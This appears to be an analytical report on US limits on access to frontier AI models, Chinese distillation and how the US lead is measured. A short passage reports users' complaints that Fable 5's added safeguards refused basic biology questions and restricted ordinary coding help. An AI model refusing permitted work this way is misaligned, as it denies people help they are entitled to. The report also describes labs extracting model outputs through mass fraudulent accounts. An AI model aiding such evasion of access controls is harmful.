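# Whether US limits on public access to frontier AI models would slow China or lose the market

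## The question and the background it needs

A few American companies make the world's most capable artificial intelligence models and sell access to nearly anyone who can pay. Chinese developers are some months behind. During 2026, officials, companies and analysts argued over whether the United States should keep offering its best models so widely. Much of the argument was about whether limiting public access would slow Chinese developers or send them customers.

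Public access means any ordinary customer can use a model, through an app or a programming interface, without special vetting. An access restriction is any rule or company decision that limits who may use a model or what they may get from it. A government can order one, or a company can adopt one itself, as Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, did in April 2026 when it gave its Mythos Preview model only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

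### The two claims

The case for restriction is that Chinese labs can improve their models by training them on the outputs of stronger ones, usually American, a technique called distillation. Anthropic wrote in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that the rapid advances of three Chinese labs "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". Anthropic has an interest in saying so, since labs that learn from Claude go on to compete with it. But an article from outside the industry, in the online law and policy journal Just Security, also argued that China's apparent efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone". If this is right, closing or narrowing access to American models would deprive Chinese labs of a source of capabilities and prolong the American lead.

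The case against limits is that customers who lose access to an American model will look for another to do the same work. The substitutes that are hardest for Washington to withdraw are models anyone can download, and many of the best of those are Chinese. When the US government ordered Anthropic to withhold two models from foreigners in June, Neil Shah of the firm Counterpoint Research predicted that the order would "push scale for Chinese open-source models" (Gordon 2026, *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*). On this view, American firms would lose revenue that pays for the next generation of models and Chinese firms would gain users, so the restriction would eventually shrink the lead it was meant to protect.

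These claims can both be true, since one is about the length of the US lead and the other is about customers and revenue. Suppose a restriction stretched the lead from four months to six, but American firms lost a fifth of their foreign customers (the numbers are invented). Both camps would have predicted correctly and could still disagree about whether the restriction was worthwhile. Both could also be wrong. Chinese labs might keep finding ways to get access, while most customers waited out the interruption or moved to a different American company. Much of the answer therefore depends on the size and timing of these effects, particularly how soon lost revenue would shorten the US lead.

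The dispute is over public access because a ban on sales to China largely exists already. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its models in China, including Hong Kong, as Gordon notes, and Anthropic also refuses to serve the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. According to Anthropic, Chinese labs gained access through commercial resellers that run large numbers of fraudulent accounts. One such network managed more than 20,000 accounts at a time and mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers. Because the labs pose as ordinary customers, measures against them tend to affect ordinary customers too, through identity checks, weaker answers or, at the extreme, no service.

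### Frontier models and how people reach them

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. It is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training is the long and expensive process of setting those numbers. Anyone who has the file and enough computers can run the model.

The frontier moves quickly. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the most capable model it had offered to the general public, and by November it was selling Fable 5.2. The new version scored 49.1% on the coding test FrontierCode 2.0, against 32.4% for Fable 5.1, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. A restriction on one named model therefore covers a frontier model only for a while, and anyone who wants to protect a lead this way has to keep restricting its successors.

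People access AI models in three ways. Most use an app, such as ChatGPT or Claude. Businesses and programmers more often use an API, which lets their software send requests to a model running on the developer's computers. Large cloud companies resell this kind of access, so a customer of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry can use Fable 5.2 through a service it already pays for. The third way is to download a model's weights and run it on one's own or rented machines, which is possible only if the developer has published the weights.

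That condition separates closed models from open-weight models. The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters private and offers the model only as a service. The developer, or a cloud company under contract to it, controls the computers that handle every request. The developer can therefore refuse one person, one country or everybody, starting with the next request. It can also treat a customer's requests differently depending on their content. Anthropic explained at the launch of Fable 5 that when the model's filters flagged a request as touching on cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer instead.

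An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone with the hardware can run it. Journalists often call these models "open-source", though the developer may keep its training data and methods private. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, published the weights of its V4 Pro model on April 24, 2026. It cannot recall the copies, and neither the Chinese nor the US government can disable them remotely.

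The hardware needed to run V4 Pro limits who can do so. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters, according to figures collected by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone would fill 1.6 terabytes of memory, a hundred times what a 16-gigabyte laptop has. Most people who use such a model will rent it from a company that runs it for them, but because the weights are open, that company need not be DeepSeek. Doubleword, a separate hosting firm, lists its prices for the model in *DeepSeek V4 Pro* and could keep serving it if DeepSeek closed.

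Governments can still forbid hosting firms on their own territory to offer a given model. Giulia Neaher, an analyst at the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, described the limits of that power in a July 2026 interview with Chen and LaMattina for *How Frontier AI Models Reshape US-China Tech Race*. She expected open models to match the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos within nine months to a year. After that, she argued, the US government could block such models at home but would have no reliable way to keep them from bad actors abroad. Her concern was security more than sales, but a customer in Jakarta who wants a model that no American official can withdraw is relying on the same limit to US control.

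A developer also decides with each release whether to publish the model's weights. A user who has downloaded open weights can keep them, but has no assurance that the developer will release the next model's weights.

### The developers

Three American companies matter most. Anthropic makes Claude, whose strongest versions in 2026 were called Fable and Mythos. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable is public, while Mythos has some safeguards removed and is for vetted users. OpenAI makes the GPT models and the ChatGPT app. Google makes Gemini. OpenAI and Google have published the weights of some smaller models, but all three companies keep their best models closed.

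Five Chinese developers are important here, and all have published the weights of major models, though not of everything they make. According to Just Security, many people described DeepSeek's early-2025 release as a Sputnik moment for American leadership in AI. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, makes the Qwen models. Moonshot AI makes Kimi. After it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, the White House adviser David Sacks warned that the United States risked losing its lead. Z.ai makes the GLM models and trades on the Hong Kong stock exchange as Knowledge Atlas. MiniMax makes models under its own name.

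As of December 2026, the strongest publicly available models were American and closed, and the strongest open-weight models were Chinese. In Anthropic's comparison table for Fable 5.2, that model scored 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2, a test of software engineering, compared with 65.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 61.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The Google model came out slightly ahead on a test of business workflows. The table includes no Chinese models. However, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of only four months in early 2026.

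### Tokens and prices

Developers measure and price the use of their models in tokens. A token is a unit of text, on average about three quarters of an English word. It can be a whole word, a number or, according to DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*, a single punctuation mark. Customers pay one rate for the tokens they send and a higher rate for the tokens the model produces, both quoted per million tokens.

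In mid-June 2026, Gordon reported that a million tokens of output cost $3.48 from the Chinese company DeepSeek's V4 Pro and $50 from Anthropic's Fable 5, about fourteen times as much. A 1,500-word report is about 2,000 tokens, so it would cost ten cents on Fable 5 and less than one cent on V4 Pro, and few people would change supplier over that difference. But companies increasingly use models as agents that work on long tasks by themselves for hours. If an agent produces ten million tokens during a large programming job, the output costs $500 on Fable 5 and about $35 on V4 Pro.

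The DeepSeek figure in that comparison was already out of date, so the comparison understates the gap. The $3.48 was V4 Pro's launch price. DeepSeek had since cut it by 75%, to $0.87, and in late May it made the cut permanent, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek made its 75% discount permanent. The AI price war just escalated*. A customer who bought directly from DeepSeek in June therefore paid about one fifty-seventh of the Fable price, though one who used a different host might well have paid more, since Doubleword lists the model at $3.48 for immediate service. But by September DeepSeek had raised its price to $1.98, and double that at peak hours. Anthropic lowered its price in November, charging $40 for Fable 5.2, which is between ten and twenty times DeepSeek's September rates.

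The price of a token is a poor guide to the price of a finished job, because a stronger model may need fewer tokens or succeed where a cheaper one fails. The payments company Stripe reported that Fable 5 took a day to make a code change that would have taken a whole team more than two months by hand. The difference between $50 and $0.87 is small compared with two months of a team's salaries. The price gap existed before any restriction did, so the customers who were paying for Fable 5 in June had presumably decided that the better model was worth the money. If a restriction made these customers switch, they might not all choose the cheapest alternative.

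### The events of 2026

Five dates recur in the dispute.

- February 23: Anthropic disclosed that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.
- April 23: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused entities mainly in China of industrial-scale distillation, in a memorandum covered by AP's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026).
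- June 12: Anthropic announced that it was suspending Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users, after the Commerce Department ordered it to withhold them from foreigners; it later restored both.
- September 8: Three US security agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai as distillers of American models, as MeriTalk reported.
- November 19: A Commerce Department rule took effect that requires licenses for advanced chips bound for overseas data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as set out in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

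Only the June order took a frontier model away from the general public, which is why so much of the evidence on substitution comes from it. The February, April and September entries are accusations, which the Chinese government rejects; ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) covers its response to the September one. The November rule concerns computing power, not access to models, but it is on the list because chips are the other thing Chinese labs obtain from American technology. If Chinese progress slows in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much of the slowdown is due to scarcer computing power and how much to any restriction on models.

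This report first covers the kinds of restriction, the size of the lead and how distillation works, because both claims depend on them. It then examines the evidence on each claim, including the June suspension and the record of earlier export controls. It next covers the reactions of Beijing and other governments, and ends with an attempt to weigh the months gained against the revenue lost.

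## The kinds of access restriction and what each one closes

Access restrictions range from keeping a model inside the company to selling it to anyone while keeping its weights private. They differ widely in what they deny a Chinese lab and in which customers they turn away, so evidence about one is often poor evidence about another. The table sorts them into six kinds. "Rival" here means a lab that wants to train on the model's outputs or copy the model itself.

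| Restriction | Who decides | What a rival can still obtain | Paying users lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No release outside the company | The developer | Published research, the knowledge of former employees, whatever it can steal | Everyone who would have bought the model |
| Release to vetted customers only | The developer, since July 2026 reportedly with government approval of the list | Outputs that leak through an approved customer | Everyone not on the list |
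| Delay between first and general release | The developer, sometimes at the government's request | The same outputs as any customer, some weeks later | Few for good, but all sales during the delay |
| Exclusion by country, ownership or nationality | The developer through its terms, or the Commerce Department through export controls | Outputs bought through resellers or under false names | The excluded group, or everyone if the developer cannot tell who belongs to it |
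| General release with identity checks, usage limits, hidden reasoning or blocked subjects | The developer, sometimes by agreement with the government | Most outputs | Customers who work on blocked subjects or will not identify themselves |
| Refusal to publish weights | The developer | Outputs, but no copy to run or modify | Customers who must run the model on their own machines |

A developer can combine these restrictions. In the second week of June 2026, Anthropic was selling Fable 5 to the general public with some subjects blocked, and offering Mythos 5 only to vetted users. It refused to provide either model to Chinese-owned companies and did not publish the weights of either.

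### No release and no published weights

Keeping a model inside the company closes off the most access. A Chinese lab cannot buy the model's outputs, even through a reseller, because nobody sells them. The developer gives up all the revenue the model would have earned, though it can use the model for its own work and keep selling older ones.

This is normally a stage before release. The White House's unpublished framework for reviewing new models would make that stage stricter than most companies would on their own. During a government review of up to 30 days, the developer would limit even its own employees' access, store the model in a high-security environment and log who used it, as Axios reported in *Scoop* (2026). Those precautions guard against theft and disloyal staff, which rules about customers cannot do.

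Withholding a model's weights restricts access the least. The leading American companies already do this with their best models, so most people debating access take it for granted. A rival can still pay to use the model as long as it can keep opening accounts, but it cannot run the model on its own chips, retrain it or examine its inner workings. The developer loses customers such as banks whose rules forbid sending client records to an outside company.

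A company that keeps its model's weights private probably gains more than it loses, because no hosting firm can sell the same model for less. A company might therefore choose this restriction for purely commercial reasons. The warning about losing the market applies less strongly here, but customers who insist on downloadable weights will often end up with a Chinese model because the best American ones can't be downloaded.

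### Vetted customers and delays

Mythos Preview is the main example of vetted access. Anthropic kept the model from the public over safety concerns, Axios reported in *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The concern was hacking. Anthropic wanted the companies it vetted to find and patch holes in their software, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The restriction also shut out Chinese labs that might have wanted to distill the model, but that was not Anthropic's reason for it.

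A lab that relies on thousands of fraudulent accounts cannot get onto a list of approved organizations by opening more accounts. It would need an approved organization, or someone who works at one, to pass along the model's outputs. That becomes easier as the list grows, and Anthropic later extended its program, Project Glasswing, to about 150 more organizations in more than fifteen countries. Nearly every other business that would have paid for the model could not use it.

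At first, Anthropic chose Glasswing's partners itself. In July 2026 CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the partner lists for Glasswing and Daybreak, a similar OpenAI program, would need government approval. Approvals would go through Gold Eagle, a new White House clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. A White House official responded that the government does not approve AI releases and that companies take part voluntarily. The official did not strictly deny the report, since approving a list of partners is different from approving a release.

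A delay is milder, because everyone gets the model eventually. For example, OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to selected partners 13 days before its general release. Few customers will change supplier over a delay that short, and a rival that learns from the model's outputs starts only 13 days later. But if the best open-weight models trail by about four months, as Epoch AI estimated for early 2026, a two-month delay would erase half the advantage that customers of the American model are paying for.

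### Exclusion by country and by owner

OpenAI began blocking API requests from China in July 2024. Such blocks depend on where a request appears to come from. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ noted that some users in China get around them with a VPN, which disguises a user's location. A Chinese company could also buy access through an office abroad.

Anthropic tried to close that second route on September 4, 2025. Its new terms exclude any organization whose ownership puts it under the control of a country where Anthropic does not sell, wherever the organization operates. This includes any entity more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in such countries. In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), Anthropic mainly argued that Chinese law can force such firms to share data and cooperate with intelligence services, but it also mentioned that they could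 use distillation to advance their own models. Distillation was not a stated reason for any of the other restrictions described so far.

The ownership test was the new element in Anthropic's policy, since OpenAI had imposed a block the year before. Semafor, in *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025), overlooked that earlier block when it called Anthropic's policy the first time a US AI company had limited sales to China. TRT World, in *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025), described the policy as the first public move of its kind by a major US AI firm and put the possible effect on revenue in the hundreds of millions, which Anthropic evidently thought was worth it.

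The rule's benefit is less clear. The Financial Times named ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba as companies it could affect, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*. But a year later, US agencies named Alibaba among the distillers of American models. An ownership test works best on companies that give their real names, which are also the ones that pay openly. When a lab buys access through a reseller's fraudulent accounts, the provider has no declared owner to check.

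### General release with conditions

Developers can also sell to nearly everyone but with restrictions. They may ask for identification, cap usage or hide the model's reasoning, the step-by-step working it produces before an answer. They may block whole subjects, as Fable 5's filters did. At launch, Fable 5 also gave weakened answers about how to build powerful AI models, a measure *Fable's Return and Fallout* called controversial.

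A Chinese lab that wanted advice on training its own model would have got less help from Fable 5 than from an unrestricted version, but it could still have trained on Fable 5's answers about programming or mathematics. The safeguards also inconvenienced people with no connection to China. After Anthropic added more safeguards in July, some users complained that the model would not answer basic biology questions and had become more restrictive about code.

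Companies may set usage limits for reasons unrelated to rivals. Anthropic planned to let subscribers spend only half of their usage credits on Fable 5 and to charge for anything beyond that, but postponed the change until after July 12. A limit like this raises the price for heavy users, but a well-funded lab can still pay for access.

### Contracts, export licenses and the June 2 order

A company's terms of service are a contract. Anthropic can change its terms without government approval and can close the account of anyone who breaks them. It can also sue, but a lawsuit is little threat to a reseller in Shenzhen.

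Under export licensing, a seller needs a license to send items controlled by the Commerce Department to certain places or people, and selling without one can be a crime. The deemed-export rule also treats showing controlled technology, typically chip designs or source code, to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's home country. An American company that wants a Chinese engineer to work on such technology may therefore have to apply for a license first. Green-card holders are normally exempt.

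Fable 5 ran on Anthropic's computers, and customers received only its answers, not its source code or weights. The Commerce Department's June 12 directive still barred foreign nationals from using it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called this the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model on national security grounds. It advised clients to check for more than direct logins, because a deemed export may also occur when a company's sales platform or coding tool passes a foreign employee's requests to a controlled model in the background.

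The third route is the voluntary review that President Trump set up on June 2, 2026, in Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It works in steps:

- The director of the National Security Agency decides, with the help of classified tests of hacking ability, whether a model is a "covered frontier model".
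- A developer that takes part gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
- The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, although Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, described them as coming before public release. The order sets no limit on how long the partners may have the model to themselves, so a developer that followed the whole procedure could wait much longer than a month before selling to the public. A draft from May would have allowed up to 90 days rather than 30, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

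The order does not penalize staying out, and its text expressly rules out reading it as authority for mandatory licensing. Critics say it amounts to licensing anyway. The progressive Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, pointed out that the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic ten days after the order, and that OpenAI limited its next release at the government's request two weeks after that. *What Should Be Done* (2026), by a writer at the Foundation for American Innovation, had reached much the same conclusion in June.

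Some of the cooperation predates the alleged threat. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in early May to let a Commerce Department center examine their models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). OpenAI was also working with the administration on GPT-5.6 before Anthropic's suspension, a source told Axios for *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). But a company gives up little by sharing a model with officials, while it loses sales by withholding the model from customers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that a limited rollout was not the company's preferred long-term approach. The critics seem right that a developer would now think hard before refusing such a request. But the pressure comes from the export-control power and would exist without the order.

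### The review since August 2026

White House staff showed companies the framework for these reviews on August 4. Axios reported that it defined a covered model as a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but did not clearly define either phrase. The order makes hacking ability the test, and how the two fit together is unclear. Officials asked for versions close to public release instead of early ones, and many companies with less advanced systems seemed likely to fall outside the reviews.

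The framework leaves out open models. An American company that published the weights of a frontier model could apparently skip the review, while one that sold the same model as a service would be expected to wait. This is backwards as a way of keeping capabilities from Chinese labs, since they could download the open model. The omission matters little in practice while the strongest American models are closed, but it suggests that the people who wrote the framework were not mainly thinking about distillation.

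The administration finalized the framework in August and kept it secret. By early September, a coalition from the left and the right was asking the administration to publish it, and most open-source developers had not received a preview, as Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. Companies were eager to become trusted partners but didn't know how to qualify, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*. This uncertainty matters for revenue because a business that can't find out whether or when it will get the next model has a reason to line up an alternative.

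Later in September, the White House wanted new OpenAI and Anthropic models to undergo a US review before Britain's AI Security Institute tested them, Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. The institute had tested Fable 5 before its June launch. In mid-October, the framework was still unpublished, and it was unclear whether companies could share covered models with foreign governments at all, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*.

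### Three hard cases

Anthropic's terms do not exclude a Chinese citizen on a work visa who writes software for an American company in California, because she is in a supported country and her employer is not Chinese-owned. Under a deemed-export control aimed at China, her employer would need a license before letting her use the model. The June directive covered every foreign national, so she and a Canadian colleague would both have lost access.

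The US order did not require a general shutdown, as the CADE Project noted in *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*. Anthropic cut off all customers because it had to be sure of complying with the exclusion by nationality. The engineer is also a poor target if the aim is to slow Chinese labs, because her employer pays for what she uses and blocking her does nothing about the resellers who supply those labs.

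Anthropic wrote its ownership rule to catch the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company, which a block based only on location would let through. The rule excludes the subsidiary if the Chinese parent owns more than half of it. Indirect holdings are harder to judge. If the parent owns 60% of a holding company that owns 60% of a startup, multiplying the shares gives the parent 36% of the startup. That is below the 50% threshold, yet the parent can outvote everyone else at both levels. Anthropic's broader wording about control would probably exclude the startup, but someone would first have to trace the chain of ownership. A Singapore company that Chinese founders started with American money would be allowed under the ownership rule.

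In the last case, the developer withholds its newest model but keeps selling an older one, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.8 throughout the June suspension. This still restricts public access to a frontier model, because the public can no longer buy the most capable one. How much the restriction matters, both for slowing China and for keeping customers, depends on how the older model compares with the best Chinese alternative. If the older model is clearly better, most customers have a reason to stay, but Chinese labs can still learn from it. If it is no better, the labs have less to gain from distilling it and customers have less reason to stay, so the restriction denies rivals more but also loses the developer more business.

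## What the US lead is and how it is measured

The US lead is the time by which the best American models precede Chinese models of equal capability, usually expressed in months. If a Chinese lab releases a model in July that is as good as the best American model of March, the lead is four months. Catch-up means that the lead gets shorter. Chinese models can improve quickly without catching up, because American models are improving too.

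Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found a 2.7% gap in test scores between the top American and Chinese models, which Caixin Global (2026) summarized as largely closed. How much time a gap in scores represents depends on how fast scores are rising. A gap of 2.7 percentage points is nearly three years of progress if the best score on a test rises by one point a year, but only about a month if it rises by 30 points a year.

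The lead can also refer to computing power or adoption. Computing power affects how fast each side can improve its models, but a lab can use it well or badly. Adoption is how much people use each country's models, and a developer can gain users by cutting prices even as its models fall further behind.

### Turning points into months

Converting a score gap into time requires a scale without a maximum score, so that it still works as models improve. Epoch AI built its Capabilities Index for this purpose. The index combines results from many tests and estimates each test's difficulty from the scores of the models that took it. The numbers are arbitrary (Epoch set GPT-5 at 150), but a five-point gain should mean the same improvement anywhere on the scale. When Epoch launched the index, a five-point gain roughly corresponded to being able to complete tasks that take a person twice as long.

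In Epoch AI's data from September 1, 2026, the best American model, Claude Fable 5, scored 162.5, and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, scored 157.3. Epoch found that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the 5.2-point gap is a US lead of a little over four months.

Epoch AI's own comparison of the two countries uses dates instead. It takes the best Chinese score on a given day and finds the last day when the best American score was no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16. American models had passed its level on March 5, when OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro. The gap is 133 days, again a little over four months.

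In November, the two methods gave different estimates of the US lead. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174, nearly 17 points above Kimi K3. That gap equals 14 months of progress at the usual rate, but American models had passed K3's level only eight months earlier. The estimates differ because Fable 5.2 was about six points above Epoch's trend line, and at the usual rate those extra points account for five of the 14 months.

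Eight months is the better figure but probably still too high, because it compares a November model with a July one. Moonshot released a stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October. Epoch also changed its scoring method in the meantime, though this moved recent models' scores by only about one point on average.

Matching dates has its own weakness, because the best score can stay flat for months between jumps. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151 in April 2026. GPT-5 had come within about a point of that in August 2025, and no American model clearly beat 151 until Gemini 3 Pro in November. Epoch AI's rule counts from November, which makes the lead five months, but counting from August would make it more than eight. This probably explains much of why Epoch's four-month estimate for open-weight models in early 2026 came with an average gap of 8 points, which would be nearly seven months at 14 points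 a year.

By Epoch's rule, the lead averaged seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025. It peaked at 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4, and never fell below four. Kimi K3 therefore brought the lead close to that minimum. But Epoch's 90% range for K3's score runs from 154.7 to 159.7, a five-point span that corresponds to about four months of progress. If a restriction lengthened the lead by two months, the change would be hard to detect by comparing one pair of models.

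### Why the estimates disagree

When DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026, the company estimated that the model was three to six months behind the frontier. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) evaluated the model and estimated a lag of about eight months. CAISI added that DeepSeek's published test results would imply a lag of only about two months, shorter than DeepSeek's own estimate.

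CAISI jointly estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, giving equal weight to hacking, software engineering, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. A model's chance of solving a task is σ(θ − δ), where σ converts any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. On CAISI's scale, each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a given task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 had about twelve times the odds. V4 Pro performed most like GPT-5, which was eight months old.

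The individual results suggest why DeepSeek and CAISI reached different figures.

| Test | Questions available to developers? | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Yes | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | Yes | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | Yes | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract reasoning) | No | 79% | 63% | 46% |
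| PortBench (translating programs) | No | 78% | 60% | 44% |

V4 Pro matched Opus 4.6, a model about two months older, on the public tests but scored 16 or 17 points lower on the two held-out tests, whose questions developers cannot study. One explanation is tuning, in which a lab trains on material that resembles a public test and raises its model's score more than its general ability. But the public tests in the table are also easier, and when every strong model scores above 90%, their scores cannot differ by much. CAISI's results do not separate these two causes.

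CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls, so the department has a stake in how large the lead appears. However, CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, a safeguard that developers' release announcements lack. An independent analysis on the forum LessWrong, *How far behind are open models?*, is consistent with CAISI's findings. It put open models eight to ten months behind on eight private tests and four to six months behind on nine public ones. Epoch likewise cites some evidence that open-weight developers tune their models to tests more aggressively, so its index may understate the gap.

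Choosing which tests to publish has a similar effect. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 with results from 35 tests. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Fable 5 on 12. Sol had come out a week earlier, so a reader could conclude that Moonshot had caught up with OpenAI, but Sol was almost four points ahead on Epoch's index.

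Independent testers disagree with each other too. Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Kimi K3.1 Pro overtook GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released only the month before, on a ten-test index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. *DAYJOB*, a set of tests from Surge AI, which sells training data, includes 60 programming tasks that call for a senior engineer's judgment. On those tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 31% and K3.1 Pro 17%. However, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored only 16%, so a low score on them does not prove that a model is months behind in general.

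The date of a comparison can matter as much as the test. In late October, Moonshot's K3.1 Pro was about to reduce the gap between the best open and closed models on Artificial Analysis' index from 12 points to 3, according to 佘's *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (2026). By December 4 it trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points, as EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) noted, because Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had all released stronger models in the intervening six weeks.

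A different scale, the Progress Index, placed K3.1 Pro among the strongest open-weight models, and EconoTimes reported that K3.1 Pro had reached the level of a closed American model within 93 days. That lag is short, but it is measured against only one model. The US lead over K3.1 Pro was longer unless that model was the best available when it came out.

Developers also forecast the lag. In June, Elon Musk expected a Chinese model as good as Fable 5 in the first quarter of 2027. Jie Tang, the head of Z.ai, replied that it would not take that long (Morales, 2026, *CEO of Chinese Anthropic rival tells Elon Musk*). Fable 5 came out on June 9, so Tang was predicting a lag of less than seven months, which is in line with Epoch's average.

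Most of this evidence fits a US lead of four to eight months in 2026. The lead is closer to four months on familiar, public tests and closer to eight on unfamiliar problems. The higher figure is probably the better guide for a business whose work is unusual.

### The public lead and the internal lead

These estimates compare models that outsiders can test. The public lead is the gap between the best American and Chinese models that anyone can use. The internal lead also counts models that developers in both countries have not released. Outsiders cannot measure it well, because developers decide what to disclose about unreleased models.

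Kimi K3 took third place on Artificial Analysis' index in July, but the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026) pointed out that the ranking excluded Anthropic's Mythos. The omission made little difference to the comparison of general ability by then, because the ranking included Fable 5, the public counterpart of Mythos 5. It would have mattered more in May, when only Anthropic's selected partners had Mythos Preview.

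Withholding a model shortens the public lead but can leave the internal lead unchanged. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5 in June, the best American model still on sale was OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. The top public score on Epoch's index fell from 162.5 to 161.7, equivalent to less than three weeks of progress. The internal lead did not change, because Anthropic still had Fable 5.

The public lead barely moved because a second American company was selling a model nearly as good. If every American developer had in July withdrawn all its models stronger than Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 157.7, Kimi K3, at 157.3, would have been about ten days behind the best model the public could buy. American labs would still have had models five points better in their own data centers.

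Headlines can blur the difference between leading open-weight models and leading all available models. Late in the suspension, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 led among open-weight models, but *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts* (James, 2026) described it as leading "the accessible field". GLM-5.2 scored 152 on Epoch's index, nearly ten points below GPT-5.5 Pro, which customers could still use.

Customers choose among the models they can buy, so the claim that restrictions would send them to China depends on the public lead. The claim that restrictions would protect American superiority is largely about the internal lead, because a government or a lab can benefit from a model it does not sell. A successful restriction could therefore look like a failure, because the gap in the published rankings would narrow from the first day. Its supporters would need other evidence that Chinese labs had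 slowed, such as the absolute scores of successive Chinese models.

### The computing gap

Chinese labs have stayed within months of the frontier despite having far less computing power. Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. The gap between the two countries' largest individual sites is even wider.

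Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, examined one of China's largest AI data centers, in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units in satellite images to estimate how much heat, and therefore how much electrical power, each building could handle. They then used Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips were probably inside, and estimated that there were about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones. Each 910C has roughly three quarters of the computing power of an H100, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a common unit.

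In that unit, Horinger has the capacity of about 81,000 H100s, or about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee and the largest in the world. The estimate is rough, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000, or about 3% to 12% of Colossus 2. Two other Chinese sites may match or slightly exceed Horinger, but the search found none close to Colossus 2.

The gap between the largest US and Chinese sites will probably widen. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the Horinger site will have 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. Epoch AI also found that the capacity of the world's largest AI data center has been doubling every seven months. If the projection and the trend both hold, Horinger will have less than 3% of the largest data center's capacity by then.

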